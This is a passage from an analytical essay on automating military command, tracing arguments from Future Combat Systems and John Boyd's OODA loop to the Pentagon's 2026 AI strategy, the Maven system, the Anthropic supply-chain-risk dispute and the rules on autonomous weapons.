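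McClure assumed that such a machine would soon be feasible, largely because computers were getting faster. He cited a forecast that they would reach 1,000 trillion calculations a second by 2004. They reached that speed in 2008, when the Army was still struggling to reconcile data from its sensors.

That struggle was part of Future Combat Systems, the Army's attempt to build a force around the new ideas. The Army wanted armored vehicles light enough to fly to a crisis, at about 20 tons compared with about 70 for an Abrams tank. They could not carry an Abrams's armor, so the Army planned to protect them with the network. Under the slogan "see first, understand first, act first", sensors, drones and robots would find the enemy first, and the crews would fire from a distance or go another way.

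The software grew from an estimated 34 million lines of code in 2003 to about 95 million in 2008, and the expected cost of the program rose from $92 billion to about $160 billion. The vehicles also got heavier. According to Reynolds, a RAND review in 2012 largely judged the program a failure and blamed overambitious schedules and shifting goals, among other causes. RAND also found that the command system had trouble with automated data fusion, the combining of many sensors' reports into one picture. SAGE's designers had also had to tell whether two reports meant one target or two, but their targets were bombers, which had no cover in the air.

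Soldiers who tested parts of the network reported a better understanding of the battlefield, as Pentagon officials told Congress. A simpler system that showed the positions of friendly vehicles proved useful in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But tracking friendly forces is easier than finding the enemy, because friendly forces share their positions. In April 2003 an American armored battalion seized a bridge over the Euphrates southwest of Baghdad. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone, later said that he had received almost no information about the enemy. That night thousands of Iraqi soldiers with dozens of armored vehicles attacked from three directions. His battalion won with heavy tanks, which could survive a surprise attack.

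Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, canceled the program's vehicles in 2009, and the Army then ended the whole program. He objected that the vehicles' designers expected better information to make up for thinner armor, despite what had happened in Iraq and Afghanistan. Roadside bombs caused the most deaths there, and they give off little that a sensor can detect before they explode.

### Which failures could better technology have prevented?

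Better equipment would have prevented some of these failures. The 38 percent success rate in the 1977 exercise would not have been so low with perfect equipment, and modern networks have largely solved that problem. Modern equipment would also have prevented most of the lost and misrouted *Liberty* messages. Later computers could have helped Future Combat Systems match up its sensor reports, at least when the sensors had detected something.

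These were failures of organization that even perfect equipment would not have prevented. The Sixth Fleet's commander did not pick up the radio, officials in 1969 did not report a loss they could not confirm, and the worldwide system had no single budget. Buying computers tended to hide these failures because a purchase looked like progress.

A third group of problems came from the enemy's ability to adapt. Better sensors would have found more trucks in Laos, but they would also have given North Vietnam more reason to build pipelines. North Vietnam used labor and fuel and lost lives in adapting, and a side that responds faster can stay ahead for a while. But the sponsors of Igloo White counted trucks as if the enemy's methods were fixed, and crews in Future Combat Systems vehicles would have depended on detecting the enemy to survive.

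Automated planning aids had trouble with situations that nobody could specify in advance. Goecks and colleagues at the Army's research laboratory describe several that the military developed in the 1990s and 2000s. One continually replanned aircraft routes during an air campaign, another turned a rough sketch of a battle into a detailed schedule, and a third was meant to predict the enemy's plan. They tended to work well once programmers had defined the problem exactly, but when a new weapon or tactic appeared, people had to rebuild the definition by hand, which was slow and expensive.

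DART largely escaped the last two problems. The ports had a known number of berths, no one was disguising one ship as another, and everyone agreed that arriving on time was better than arriving late. Iraq could have changed this by attacking the ports in earnest during the buildup, but it did not.

Goecks and colleagues hope that software that learns from simulated battles will need much less rebuilding by hand, which would remove a weakness of the older systems. Somebody still has to write the simulation and decide what counts as winning in it, a worry Wiener raised about war games in 1960.

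## Did John Boyd's theory call for faster machines?

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned theorist who died in 1997, wanted faster decisions, but he looked for speed mainly in people who had trained together. He thought the Pentagon was wrong to answer failures of command by buying more equipment. Advocates of automated command often cite him. He described decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Many readers take his lesson to be that whoever completes the loop faster wins, which makes buying a computer that completes it in seconds seem like the natural next step.

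Boyd flew in Korea at the very end of the war, taught air combat for six years, helped design the F-15 and F-16 fighters, and retired as a colonel in 1975. He published almost nothing. He gave briefings, which he kept changing and which grew to 327 slides and 15 hours. Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018) collects them, with an introduction by Grant Hammond, who taught at the Air War College.

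### A picture that goes out of date

"Destruction and Creation", which Boyd finished in September 1976, is one of his few essays. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and organizations want to survive and to stay free to act.
2. For this they need a mental picture of the world that is good enough to act on.
3. The world keeps changing, so a fixed picture fits it less and less well.
4. Refining the picture from the inside makes the mismatch worse.
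5. People must therefore break the picture into pieces and build a new one, using pieces from elsewhere.

In a later briefing, Boyd illustrated the last step with the example of building a snowmobile from skis, an outboard motor, bicycle handlebars and the rubber treads of a toy tank. These parts are unrelated until someone takes them out of their usual settings and combines them.

Boyd worried that people would examine options that no longer fit the world, whereas Herbert Simon had worried that they could not examine enough options. Suppose a headquarters has a correct list of 100 enemy habits, and each month the enemy changes a tenth of the habits the list still has right. After a year, about 28 entries are right (100 × 0.9¹²). A faster computer would search the list sooner, but the other 72 entries would still be wrong.

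Boyd supported the fourth step with three results from mathematics and physics.

| Result | What it establishes | What Boyd inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's incompleteness theorems | A consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable and cannot prove its own consistency | Nobody can fully check a picture of the world from inside it |
| Heisenberg's uncertainty principle | The more exactly a particle's position is fixed, the less exact its momentum (Δx × Δp ≥ h/4π) | Observation has limits, and straining for precision eventually adds confusion |
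| Second law of thermodynamics | Entropy, a measure of disorder, does not decrease in an isolated system | A mind or an organization that shuts out the world becomes more disordered |

Boyd's appeals to Gödel's theorem, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics work as analogies but not as proofs. Gödel's theorem applies to systems of axioms, and a general's picture of the enemy is not one. If a radar located a 10-ton aircraft to within a millimeter, Heisenberg's limit on knowing its speed would be far less than a billionth of a billionth of a meter per second. The second law concerns physical systems, and nobody has shown that opinions obey it. Boyd partly conceded this in a later slide, where he explained that looking inward causes confusion because the environment "intrudes" and labeled this explanation "my view".

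Chet Richards, who worked with Boyd on the essay, denies in *How Boyd used Gödel, Heisenberg, and the Second Law* (2017), on the website Slightly East of New, that Boyd meant the three principles as analogies. In *Far from Analogies* (2017), he finds at least one of them in five of the seven works Boyd completed after leaving the Air Force. That shows how seriously Boyd took the principles, but the argument from particles to headquarters is still missing steps. Boyd's conclusion doesn't need those steps, because North Vietnam's pipelines and bypasses are better evidence that an enemy will make a fixed picture wrong.

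### The loop he drew

Boyd talked about "operating inside" an opponent's OODA loop from at least the mid-1970s, but for years he did not write down what the loop was. As late as 1989 he described it as four steps in a row, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*. In this version, which is the one in common use, a radar crew sees an aircraft, works out that it is hostile, decides to fire and fires, then looks again.

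Boyd's drawing of June 1995 is more complicated. The printer cut off part of it in the 2018 book, so Air University's *Errata* supplies the whole diagram. Orientation is a large box containing a person's genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences and new information, along with the process of taking ideas apart and recombining them. Arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" run from this box directly to observation and action. Boyd also labeled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test".

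The extra arrows change what it means to be fast. The arrow to observation means that people look for what they already expect. In 1941 the officer who took the call from the Opana radar received an accurate report but dismissed it because he was expecting American bombers. The arrow to action means that a well-trained pilot can respond without a separate decision, so there may be no decision step for a computer to speed up. And if an action is a test, its result may show that a side has misunderstood the whole situation, which it can miss if it only repeats the four steps faster.

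### What happened over Korea?

Boyd's thinking about speed began with air combat. Timothy Grayson, a former Air Force official who now works for the defense contractor Leidos, retells the story in a chapter of *Human, Machine, War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025). The American F-86 and the Soviet-built MiG-15 performed similarly, yet American pilots seemed to win far more often. The F-86 maneuvered better and had a larger canopy, so its pilot could see more. Boyd generalized this into a preference for *fast transients*, quick changes from one maneuver to another. If an F-86 changes direction every two seconds and a MiG pilot needs three seconds to answer each change, the MiG pilot is two moves behind after 12 seconds.

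The size of the American advantage is disputed. The Air Force credited F-86 pilots with shooting down 792 MiGs and recorded 78 F-86s lost in air combat, a ratio of about 10 to 1, which Hammond repeats as fact. Historians who have compared both sides' records usually arrive at much lower figures, and some think the contest with experienced Soviet pilots was close to even. Pilots can overcount in good faith, as bomber crews did over Laos, because a smoking aircraft may still get home. If, for example, a third of the 792 MiGs survived and MiGs shot down 50 percent more F-86s than the Air Force recorded, the ratio would be 528 to 117, or about 4.5 to 1.

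Even an exact ratio would not explain why the Americans won. Many of them had flown in the Second World War, while many Chinese and North Korean pilots were beginners. In Vietnam, the American ratio fell to nearly 1 to 1. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, Raska (2025) blames unreliable missiles and rigid tactics, among other causes. He adds that the Navy's results improved dramatically after it opened its Top Gun training program in 1969. This was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a pilot's training mattered at least as much as the aircraft's quickness.

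### Tempo without computers

In the 1980s Boyd's ideas reached the Marine Corps and the Army, which were looking for ways to beat larger forces. Hammond gives him, General Al Gray and Colonel Mike Wyly much of the credit for the Marines' adoption of *maneuver warfare*, in which a force tries to break up the enemy through surprise and movement instead of wearing it down. For five years Boyd taught every Marine officer who took the basic course at Quantico, and in 1989 the Marines put the approach into a manual, *Warfighting*.

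Boyd also talked often with Generals Donn Starry and Huba Wass de Czege about AirLand Battle, the doctrine the Army published in 1982 for fighting the Soviet Union in Europe. But Furse (2024) argues in *Fighting Smart* that historians have overstated Boyd's part in the Army's reforms. He traces much of Starry's thinking to James G. Miller, a psychiatrist and university president who told Starry about *living systems theory* at a cocktail party in 1977. Miller's book treated everything from a cell to an international organization as a system that has about 20 working parts, takes in matter, energy and information, and adapts to its surroundings.

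Starry and his officers wanted to replace the centralized, numerical management they associated with Robert McNamara and blamed for failure in Vietnam. Miller's theory gave them a scientific argument for letting officers act on their own initiative while coordinating with other units. German officers, who had long practiced decentralized command, also influenced them. One of Starry's colonels admitted that most field commanders would not listen to talk of living systems, so the reformers dropped Miller's jargon. Furse cites letters and research papers that show their interest in Miller's theory, but without the jargon it is harder to tell how much of the published doctrine came from it.

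All of these reformers linked tempo to decentralized command. Suppose a lieutenant finds an unguarded bridge and must ask permission through three levels of headquarters. If each level takes 15 minutes to pass the question up and 15 to pass the answer down, permission takes 90 minutes. A lieutenant who already knows that the general wants to be across the river today can start crossing in five. A better network might cut the 90 minutes to ten, but if the network is jammed, the answer might never arrive. A lieutenant who needs no permission avoids the delay and doesn't depend on the network, but she may cross into a trap that headquarters knew about.

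In a briefing called "Organic Design for Command and Control", Boyd listed recent failures, including the evacuation of Saigon and the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. He complained that the institutional response was more sensors, more satellites and "more and better computers". He instead wanted officers with different skills to go through many varied situations together until they saw things in similar ways and needed few words to cooperate.

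He also wanted commanders to see things for themselves. He cited Yeshayahu Gavish, an Israeli general who spent much of the 1967 war visiting his units because he saw no alternative to "looking into a subordinate's eyes". He also cited his own use of a lawyer and a comptroller, apparently as extra observers around the base, at Nakhon Phanom, which housed Igloo White's computer center.

This method has limits that Boyd's examples tend not to show. Gavish had three divisions within helicopter range, but an American commander may have forces spread across an ocean. Officers who change jobs every two years, or who serve beside allies they have just met, have little time to develop a common outlook.

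### The case for the fastest loop

Grayson writes that "The fastest OODA loop wins." Pentagon officials who promise faster decisions rely on the same reading of Boyd, and his slides support it. In "Patterns of Conflict" he wrote that to win, "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries". He asked for quick sensors, quick-firing weapons and aircraft that could change direction quickly. If one side completes its loop in 10 minutes and the other takes 30, the faster side acts three times before the slower one can answer its first move. Computers can shorten several parts of the loop, so on this reading an armed force should automate as much of the loop as possible.

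But Boyd explains on the same slide that fast, unpredictable moves keep the enemy from forming an accurate picture of what is happening. Speed is therefore a way to confuse the enemy, and slower deception can do the same. Boyd also warned that speed and variety without harmony and initiative lead to chaos on one's own side. He expected higher headquarters to work at a slower rhythm than small units in order to hold the whole force together.

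### The case for human orientation

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Machine-learning systems generalize from past or simulated data toward goals people have chosen, so they do best when the next case resembles earlier ones. War produces new situations, and an enemy has good reason to create them. Commanders also face questions that no data can settle, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives. Johnson thinks Boyd used "orientation" to mean dealing with these problems, and that machines are bad at it. He therefore expects AI to make human judgment more important.

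Johnson argues that restricting AI to small tactical decisions would not avoid the problem, because a corporal's decision can have strategic effects. Even a machine that only sorts reports influences a commander, because it omits some of them. Johnson also fears that generals with excellent data will be tempted to direct distant platoons themselves. Junior officers would then get less practice making decisions and would be unprepared if the enemy cut their communications.

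Part of this argument has become less convincing. Johnson wrote that people, unlike machines, can reason from a surprising fact to its best explanation. Four years later, Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, considers AI particularly valuable for helping people do this. Johnson's point about goals holds up better, because even a machine that explains the enemy's behavior well doesn't settle what a war is worth. His worry about inexperienced junior officers also doesn't depend on machines being weak.

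### Twelve companies in the wrong valley

A simple case shows how speed can hurt. Blue is defending two valleys, one in the north and one in the south, and keeps 12 companies in reserve between them, an hour's drive from each. Red plans to attack in the south at noon, and all morning it runs decoy vehicles and false radio traffic in the north.

Blue's software reviews the evidence every five minutes and each time sends one company toward the valley where an attack looks more likely. Between 10:00 and 11:00 it makes 12 decisions and sends all 12 companies north. At noon Red attacks in the south and needs 90 minutes to break through. Blue's companies need two hours to drive from one valley to the other, so they arrive at 14:00, half an hour too late.

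Now suppose Blue follows the same rule but decides only once an hour. At 11:00 it is just as wrong about Red's plan, but it sends only one company north before its next decision. At noon it sees the real attack and sends the other 11 south, where they arrive at 13:00, in time to stop Red.

If Blue had understood the deception, the fast software would have had all 12 companies waiting in the south at noon. Speed therefore increased both the benefit of reading the situation correctly and the harm from misreading it. More data would not necessarily have helped Blue, because software like Ward Edwards's could count each of Red's decoys and false messages as separate evidence when they were all part of one plan.

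The example does not show that people would have done better. In 1944 the Germans knew that an invasion of France was imminent, but Allied deception had convinced them it would come at the Pas de Calais. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes how Hitler and his high command held back armored reinforcements long enough for the Allies to secure their beachhead in Normandy. These were experienced commanders, so even if orientation is what machines do worst, people may not do it well enough to be a safe alternative.

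### Dividing the loop between people and machines

Despite his slogan, Grayson gives observing and acting to machines but leaves most deciding to people, with machines as advisers. He also gives machines a slight edge in orienting, which seems to contradict Johnson. But by orienting Grayson mostly means calculations such as whether a fighter has the speed and fuel to catch a target. He puts the commander's intent, possible deception and the wider situation under deciding, whereas Boyd would have counted much of this as orientation. Grayson and Johnson both leave that work mainly to people, so they disagree less than their labels suggest.

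In one of Grayson's examples, an officer directing a group of fighters has more targets than the fighters can handle. Software finds nearby units that might help and marks each one green, yellow or red according to whether it could physically help. The officers then negotiate who will take which target, and the software works out the details. This resembles Licklider's partnership, since the software saves the officers time searching but doesn't choose the priorities.

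Grayson also cites a 2019 war game that DARPA sponsored. One force had many varied, cheaper units and simple software to help its commander, while the other was conventional. The mixed force's commander made more decisions and lost more units, but achieved objectives that the conventional force could not. Grayson thinks this commander was faster partly because risking a cheap drone takes less thought than risking a destroyer. That is plausible, but the forces differed in equipment and software, so it is unclear from the game how much the software contributed.

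Pfaff goes back to "Destruction and Creation" and asks how well a whole team of people and machines fits its surroundings. In his opening example, software detects armored vehicles spread too widely for a defense and too irregularly for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the vehicles may be a feint or protecting something valuable, such as air defenses. They direct the software to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation, and they revise their interpretation as evidence arrives.

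*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a shorter commentary, argues that the advantage comes from adapting faster than the enemy, not simply from deciding faster. It proposes judging a team by whether it presents the situation clearly, produces plausible explanations and improves with feedback. These standards are sensible, but the vehicle example is imaginary, and the commentary offers no trial showing that teams that score well on them also win.

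A staff could apply the last standard by writing down ten things each week that it expects the enemy to do. If eight of them happen in the first week and only four in the third, the staff's picture of the enemy is going out of date, however quickly it produces plans. But a clever enemy can make the small predictions come true until the day of the attack. In May 1944, a German staff that predicted more radio traffic opposite the Pas de Calais and more bombing of the area would have scored well, although the Allies were about to land in Normandy.

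## Which post-war arguments are used for AI in command today?

American officials give four main reasons for using AI in command. They argue that war is too fast for people, that it produces too much data, that people and machines work better together than apart, and that rivals will automate if the United States does not. All four reasons date from the first decades after the Second World War. The software and the range of decisions that officials want it to help with have changed much more than the reasons have.

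### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out current policy in a memorandum dated January 9, 2026, which the Department of War (2026) issued as its AI strategy. He ordered an "AI-first" force and seven priority projects, each with a single leader and monthly progress reports. The project closest to command is Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An AI agent is a program that carries out a series of steps toward a goal on its own. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result.

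Hegseth used the heading "Speed Wins" mostly to mean the speed of adopting AI, not the speed of battle. He wanted commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. He also wrote, without estimating either risk, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that models don't always behave as people intend.

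The 30-day rule makes it hard for officers to get to know the software. If a supplier releases a new model every two months and a staff needs three months to learn where a model tends to go wrong, the staff will always be using a model it doesn't yet understand.

The office that teaches the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI is also short of staff. It had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The article describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including systems that identify targets and aid tactical decisions. Six officials had found risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their requirements did not match the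 guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

### What the systems do

| System | What it does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Gives staff commercial chatbots for writing, research and analyzing files, and lets them build their own agents | Whether to trust and use the result |
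| Maven Smart System | Combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and manage targets | Whether something is a lawful target, and whether to strike it |
| Agent Network | Is to link AI agents that help with planning, battle management and targeting | Every targeting decision, according to the Pentagon |

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By July it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, according to *Cameron Stanley*, Jane Edwards's (2026) article about the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Two more chatbots followed in September (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*). That month, the platform had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), about two-thirds of the Pentagon's three million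 military and civilian personnel.

These figures are good evidence that the platform is used, but weak evidence that it affects command. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot You've Probably Never Heard Of*, early users liked it for memos, slides and award recommendations. Some service members doubted that it could do much more, and some officials worried about invented facts and leaks of sensitive data. Drafting memos is the kind of staff work that Licklider, in 1960, wanted machines to take over, and few of the users are likely to be directing forces.

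The Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, matters more. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 by using machine learning to label objects in drone video, and it now combines many kinds of intelligence. Suppose a satellite image shows what may be a missile launcher. The software marks it on a map, an analyst compares it with drone video and radio intercepts, and the software lists the aircraft within range. An officer then decides whether to attack. These steps are much like those of a SAGE interception, but the launcher may be parked in a village, and there is no flight plan to check it against.

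In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a formal program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes it in *Defining Autonomy* as effectively the backbone of Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). JADC2 is the Pentagon's attempt to connect sensors and commanders across all the services. CSIS also points out that Maven was designed for intelligence and targeting. It does not plan missions, keep friendly aircraft out of each other's way or direct thousands of drones at once.

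Officers are already preparing for software that initiates actions itself. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine contrasts current systems, in which a person initiates each action, with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The person would move from being in the loop to being on the loop. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current systems. But the official did not explain which decisions count as critical. Choosing which 50 of 500 possible targets an officer sees first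 might not count, although it could determine what the officer attacks.

### Claude and the war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, began on February 28, 2026. Press reports the following month described officers using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through Maven. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support the war even after its talks with the company had collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) summarizes. The public evidence does not establish how much any particular strike depended on Claude. The Pentagon says commanders made every decision.

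The talks had been about who decides what a commander may use the software for. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Hegseth's strategy required all new AI contracts to allow this. Anthropic refused two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February President Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated it a *supply chain risk*, a label that bars contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon. American officials had normally reserved it for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

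Hegseth issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the first was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why.

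Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and found reasons later (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On November 18 the government opposed the request, which was still pending two days later (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it because in three major cases since 2018 that court had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

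Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on November 20 that, besides the two disputed uses, Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He also said the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for war. If he is right about the terms, the company objected to much of what Agent Network is for. But his account is hard to reconcile with the reported use of Claude in the war with Iran.

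The Pentagon's practical worry is reasonable, because an officer needs to know before an operation what the software will refuse to do. The officer can learn of a limit in advance if it is written into a contract, but an update might change the model's behavior without anyone in the headquarters noticing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude and could send out updates. The same is true of every company that sells the Pentagon a model, and the 30-day rule makes updates more frequent. But the majority saw a particular danger in Anthropic because it admits building restrictions into Claude.

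Some officers also took Anthropic's worry seriously. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force lieutenant general who first led Project Maven, sympathized with the company and thought language models were not ready for use in fully autonomous weapons.

Commanders in 1961 would also have depended on programmers elsewhere, but those programmers worked for the Navy or its contractors, and a commander could in principle order them to change the program. The companies that make today's models sell mainly to the public, and the Pentagon is only one of their many customers.

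### The rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets after an operator has switched it on, with nobody needing to intervene again. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding.

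In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that week. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text would still apply. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their own judgment. A Senate version of the annual defense bill would make human judgment a legal requirement, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* finds that it does not explain what this judgment would involve.

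CSIS wants the directive to cover command software as well as drones and missiles, because the software can select a target and then send a drone to it. This is a sensible reading of the existing definition. But CSIS would also include any AI agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could cover a program that schedules fuel trucks for a bomber base.

Even the wider definition would not cover Maven if an officer approved each of its recommendations within two seconds. The officer would have intervened, so the system would not be autonomous under the directive.

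### "War is too fast for people"

The targeting doctrine contains the boldest recent version of the argument from speed. It suggests that the pace of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, though NDTV reports that it does not supply them.

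The argument behind SAGE, that attacks can come too fast for people to handle unaided, is still convincing for defense. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, argued in its 2021 final report that people could not keep up unaided with AI-driven cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile attacks. In each case, the enemy determines how much time the defenders have to respond. If 40 drones arrive within two minutes, a crew has three seconds for each, which is too little time for anyone to weigh every decision.

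Officials now extend the argument for speed to choosing targets for American attacks. SAGE was built to track bombers flying toward American cities, whereas a headquarters building or a naval base will usually be in the same place tomorrow. The case for speed is much stronger for targets that move, such as a missile launcher that drives away ten minutes after firing.

In an air campaign the attacker also sets much of its own pace. If 20 officers work 12 hours each to check 1,000 fixed targets for the first day of a war, they have about 14 minutes per target. If the commander spreads the same attacks over four days, they have almost an hour. The commander may have good reasons to strike everything on the first day, since surprise is easily lost and the enemy will start moving things. But the shortage of time then results from the commander's plan, and buying faster software is only one way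 to deal with it. Having enough time to check targets matters wherever a target is close to civilians, as at Minab in Iran, where a strike beside a naval base hit an elementary school.

Software also helps create the speed that it is supposed to help people handle. In the 1950s, the speed of Soviet jet bombers limited the time available to respond, and improving American computers did not reduce that time. When both sides use software to find and attack targets, each side's improvements shorten the time the other has to respond.

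### "There is too much data"

CSIS combines two separate problems when it argues that people cannot handle "the data volume or decision tempo" of a war fought with drones. A staff with a month to plan may still have more reports than it can read, while a captain with 20 seconds to decide may have only one blip to interpret.

The Pentagon's 2022 JADC2 strategy addressed the volume of information with the formula "sense, make sense, and act". Van Creveld's warning applies here too, because a headquarters that can see more tends to request more information.

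The largest technical change is that today's systems learn from examples how to interpret information, whereas the expert systems of the 1980s applied written rules. A vision model can find a truck in a photograph without a written definition of a truck, and a language model can summarize an interrogation, a weather forecast and a logistics table in one paragraph. Learning from examples removes much of the labor that made older systems so expensive to update.

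Learned models also fail differently from expert systems. When an expert system put a damaged ship in the wrong category, an engineer could find out why. A language model can write a fluent, plausible summary that leaves out the important report, and there is no faulty rule to correct. The 1961 Navy paper said commanders should understand a program's criteria, but nobody writes the criteria a learned model uses.

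Ward Edwards's problem with dependent reports remains. A language model might detect identical wording in three agents' reports, but it can't detect a conversation between the agents that no report mentions.

CSIS finds that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike on one target with one small drone takes three to six people. At four people per drone, 1,000 drones in the air would need 4,000 people. Suppose instead that software flies the drones and a supervisor makes a one-minute decision about each drone every ten minutes. One person can then supervise ten drones, which cuts the number of people to 100, but each of them is busy all the time. With 20 drones per supervisor, half the decisions must wait or the software must make them. If an armed force buys software to save labor, the software can therefore end up making decisions that nobody chose to delegate.

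Some of the overload comes from how the Pentagon is organized, as it did in the 1960s. The Marine Corps has a license for Maven, but the Navy, the Air Force and the Army are each also building their own command networks. In May 2026 the Army brought contractors together at Fort Carson, Colorado, to make their systems exchange data. Better AI can translate between incompatible systems, but it can't make the services agree to use a single system.

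### "People and machines do better together"

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, promised in June 2026 that a network of AI agents would give commanders better information faster while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded after the commission finished its work, also treats command as a human task that machines support.

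In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, who commanded American soldiers in South Korea, told reporters that he was using a chatbot to think about how he made decisions. This is the partnership between people and computers that Licklider proposed. Language models have removed one of its main obstacles, since an officer can now ask a question in ordinary English and change it after reading the answer.

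Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer applied the idea to the organization of headquarters in *Rethinking the Napoleonic Staff*, a 2025 CSIS report. They argued that American staffs have grown too large and slow and still follow a nineteenth-century pattern, with separate sections for intelligence, operations, supply and other functions. They wanted smaller teams of officers who work with AI agents and keep revising the plan as the agents return results. A smaller headquarters would also be harder for an enemy to find and hit.

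Licklider and Edwards both left the hypotheses to people, but a language model can generate them. If officers ask why an enemy brigade has stopped moving, the model might list a fuel shortage, a trap and a change of orders. This could help a staff that has fixed on one explanation, as American officers did before Pearl Harbor. But it also gives the software more influence over how the staff understands the situation. If the brigade has stopped because its commander wants to surrender, but the model doesn't list that reason and no officer thinks of it, even a careful staff will choose a wrong explanation.

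Using AI agents for staff work affects authority as well as workload. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* (National Defense University), argue that the Pentagon's new push for AI is reconfiguring decision-making authority. A colonel who prepared three options for a general had to defend them in person, but if an agent prepares them, no colonel is answerable for the work. Jensen and Strohmeyer's design keeps officers in the discussion, which helps only if they have time to question the agents.

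The word "partnership" therefore covers very different arrangements. A planner who works back and forth with a model on supply routes is close to what Licklider had in mind. But the strategy describes Agent Network as covering everything from campaign planning to the execution of the kill chain, which also includes cases where a person approves what several agents have already prepared.

### "Rivals will automate if we do not"

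In September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham reports. Hegseth likewise calls military AI a race in his strategy. A week after the AI officer's remark, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer and complained that war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He was again referring to the speed of buying and fielding equipment.

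Competition also drove the post-war programs, but the threat was usually a rival's weapons, whereas today it is the rival's automation. The United States built SAGE because the Soviet Union had bombers and an atomic bomb, and it would have wanted SAGE even if the Soviets had still run their own air defense by hand. Fear of a rival's computers did appear early. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned that a Soviet commitment to cybernetics might give Moscow a great advantage, though he was thinking mainly of industry. The Strategic Computing program of 1983 was partly a response to Japan, an ally.

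That makes the argument harder to test. American analysts could try to count Soviet bombers, yet in the mid-1950s they greatly overestimated how many the Soviet Union would build. Photographs can't show how much a Chinese headquarters relies on its software, so each government can assume the worst about the other and treat the other's response as proof that it was right.

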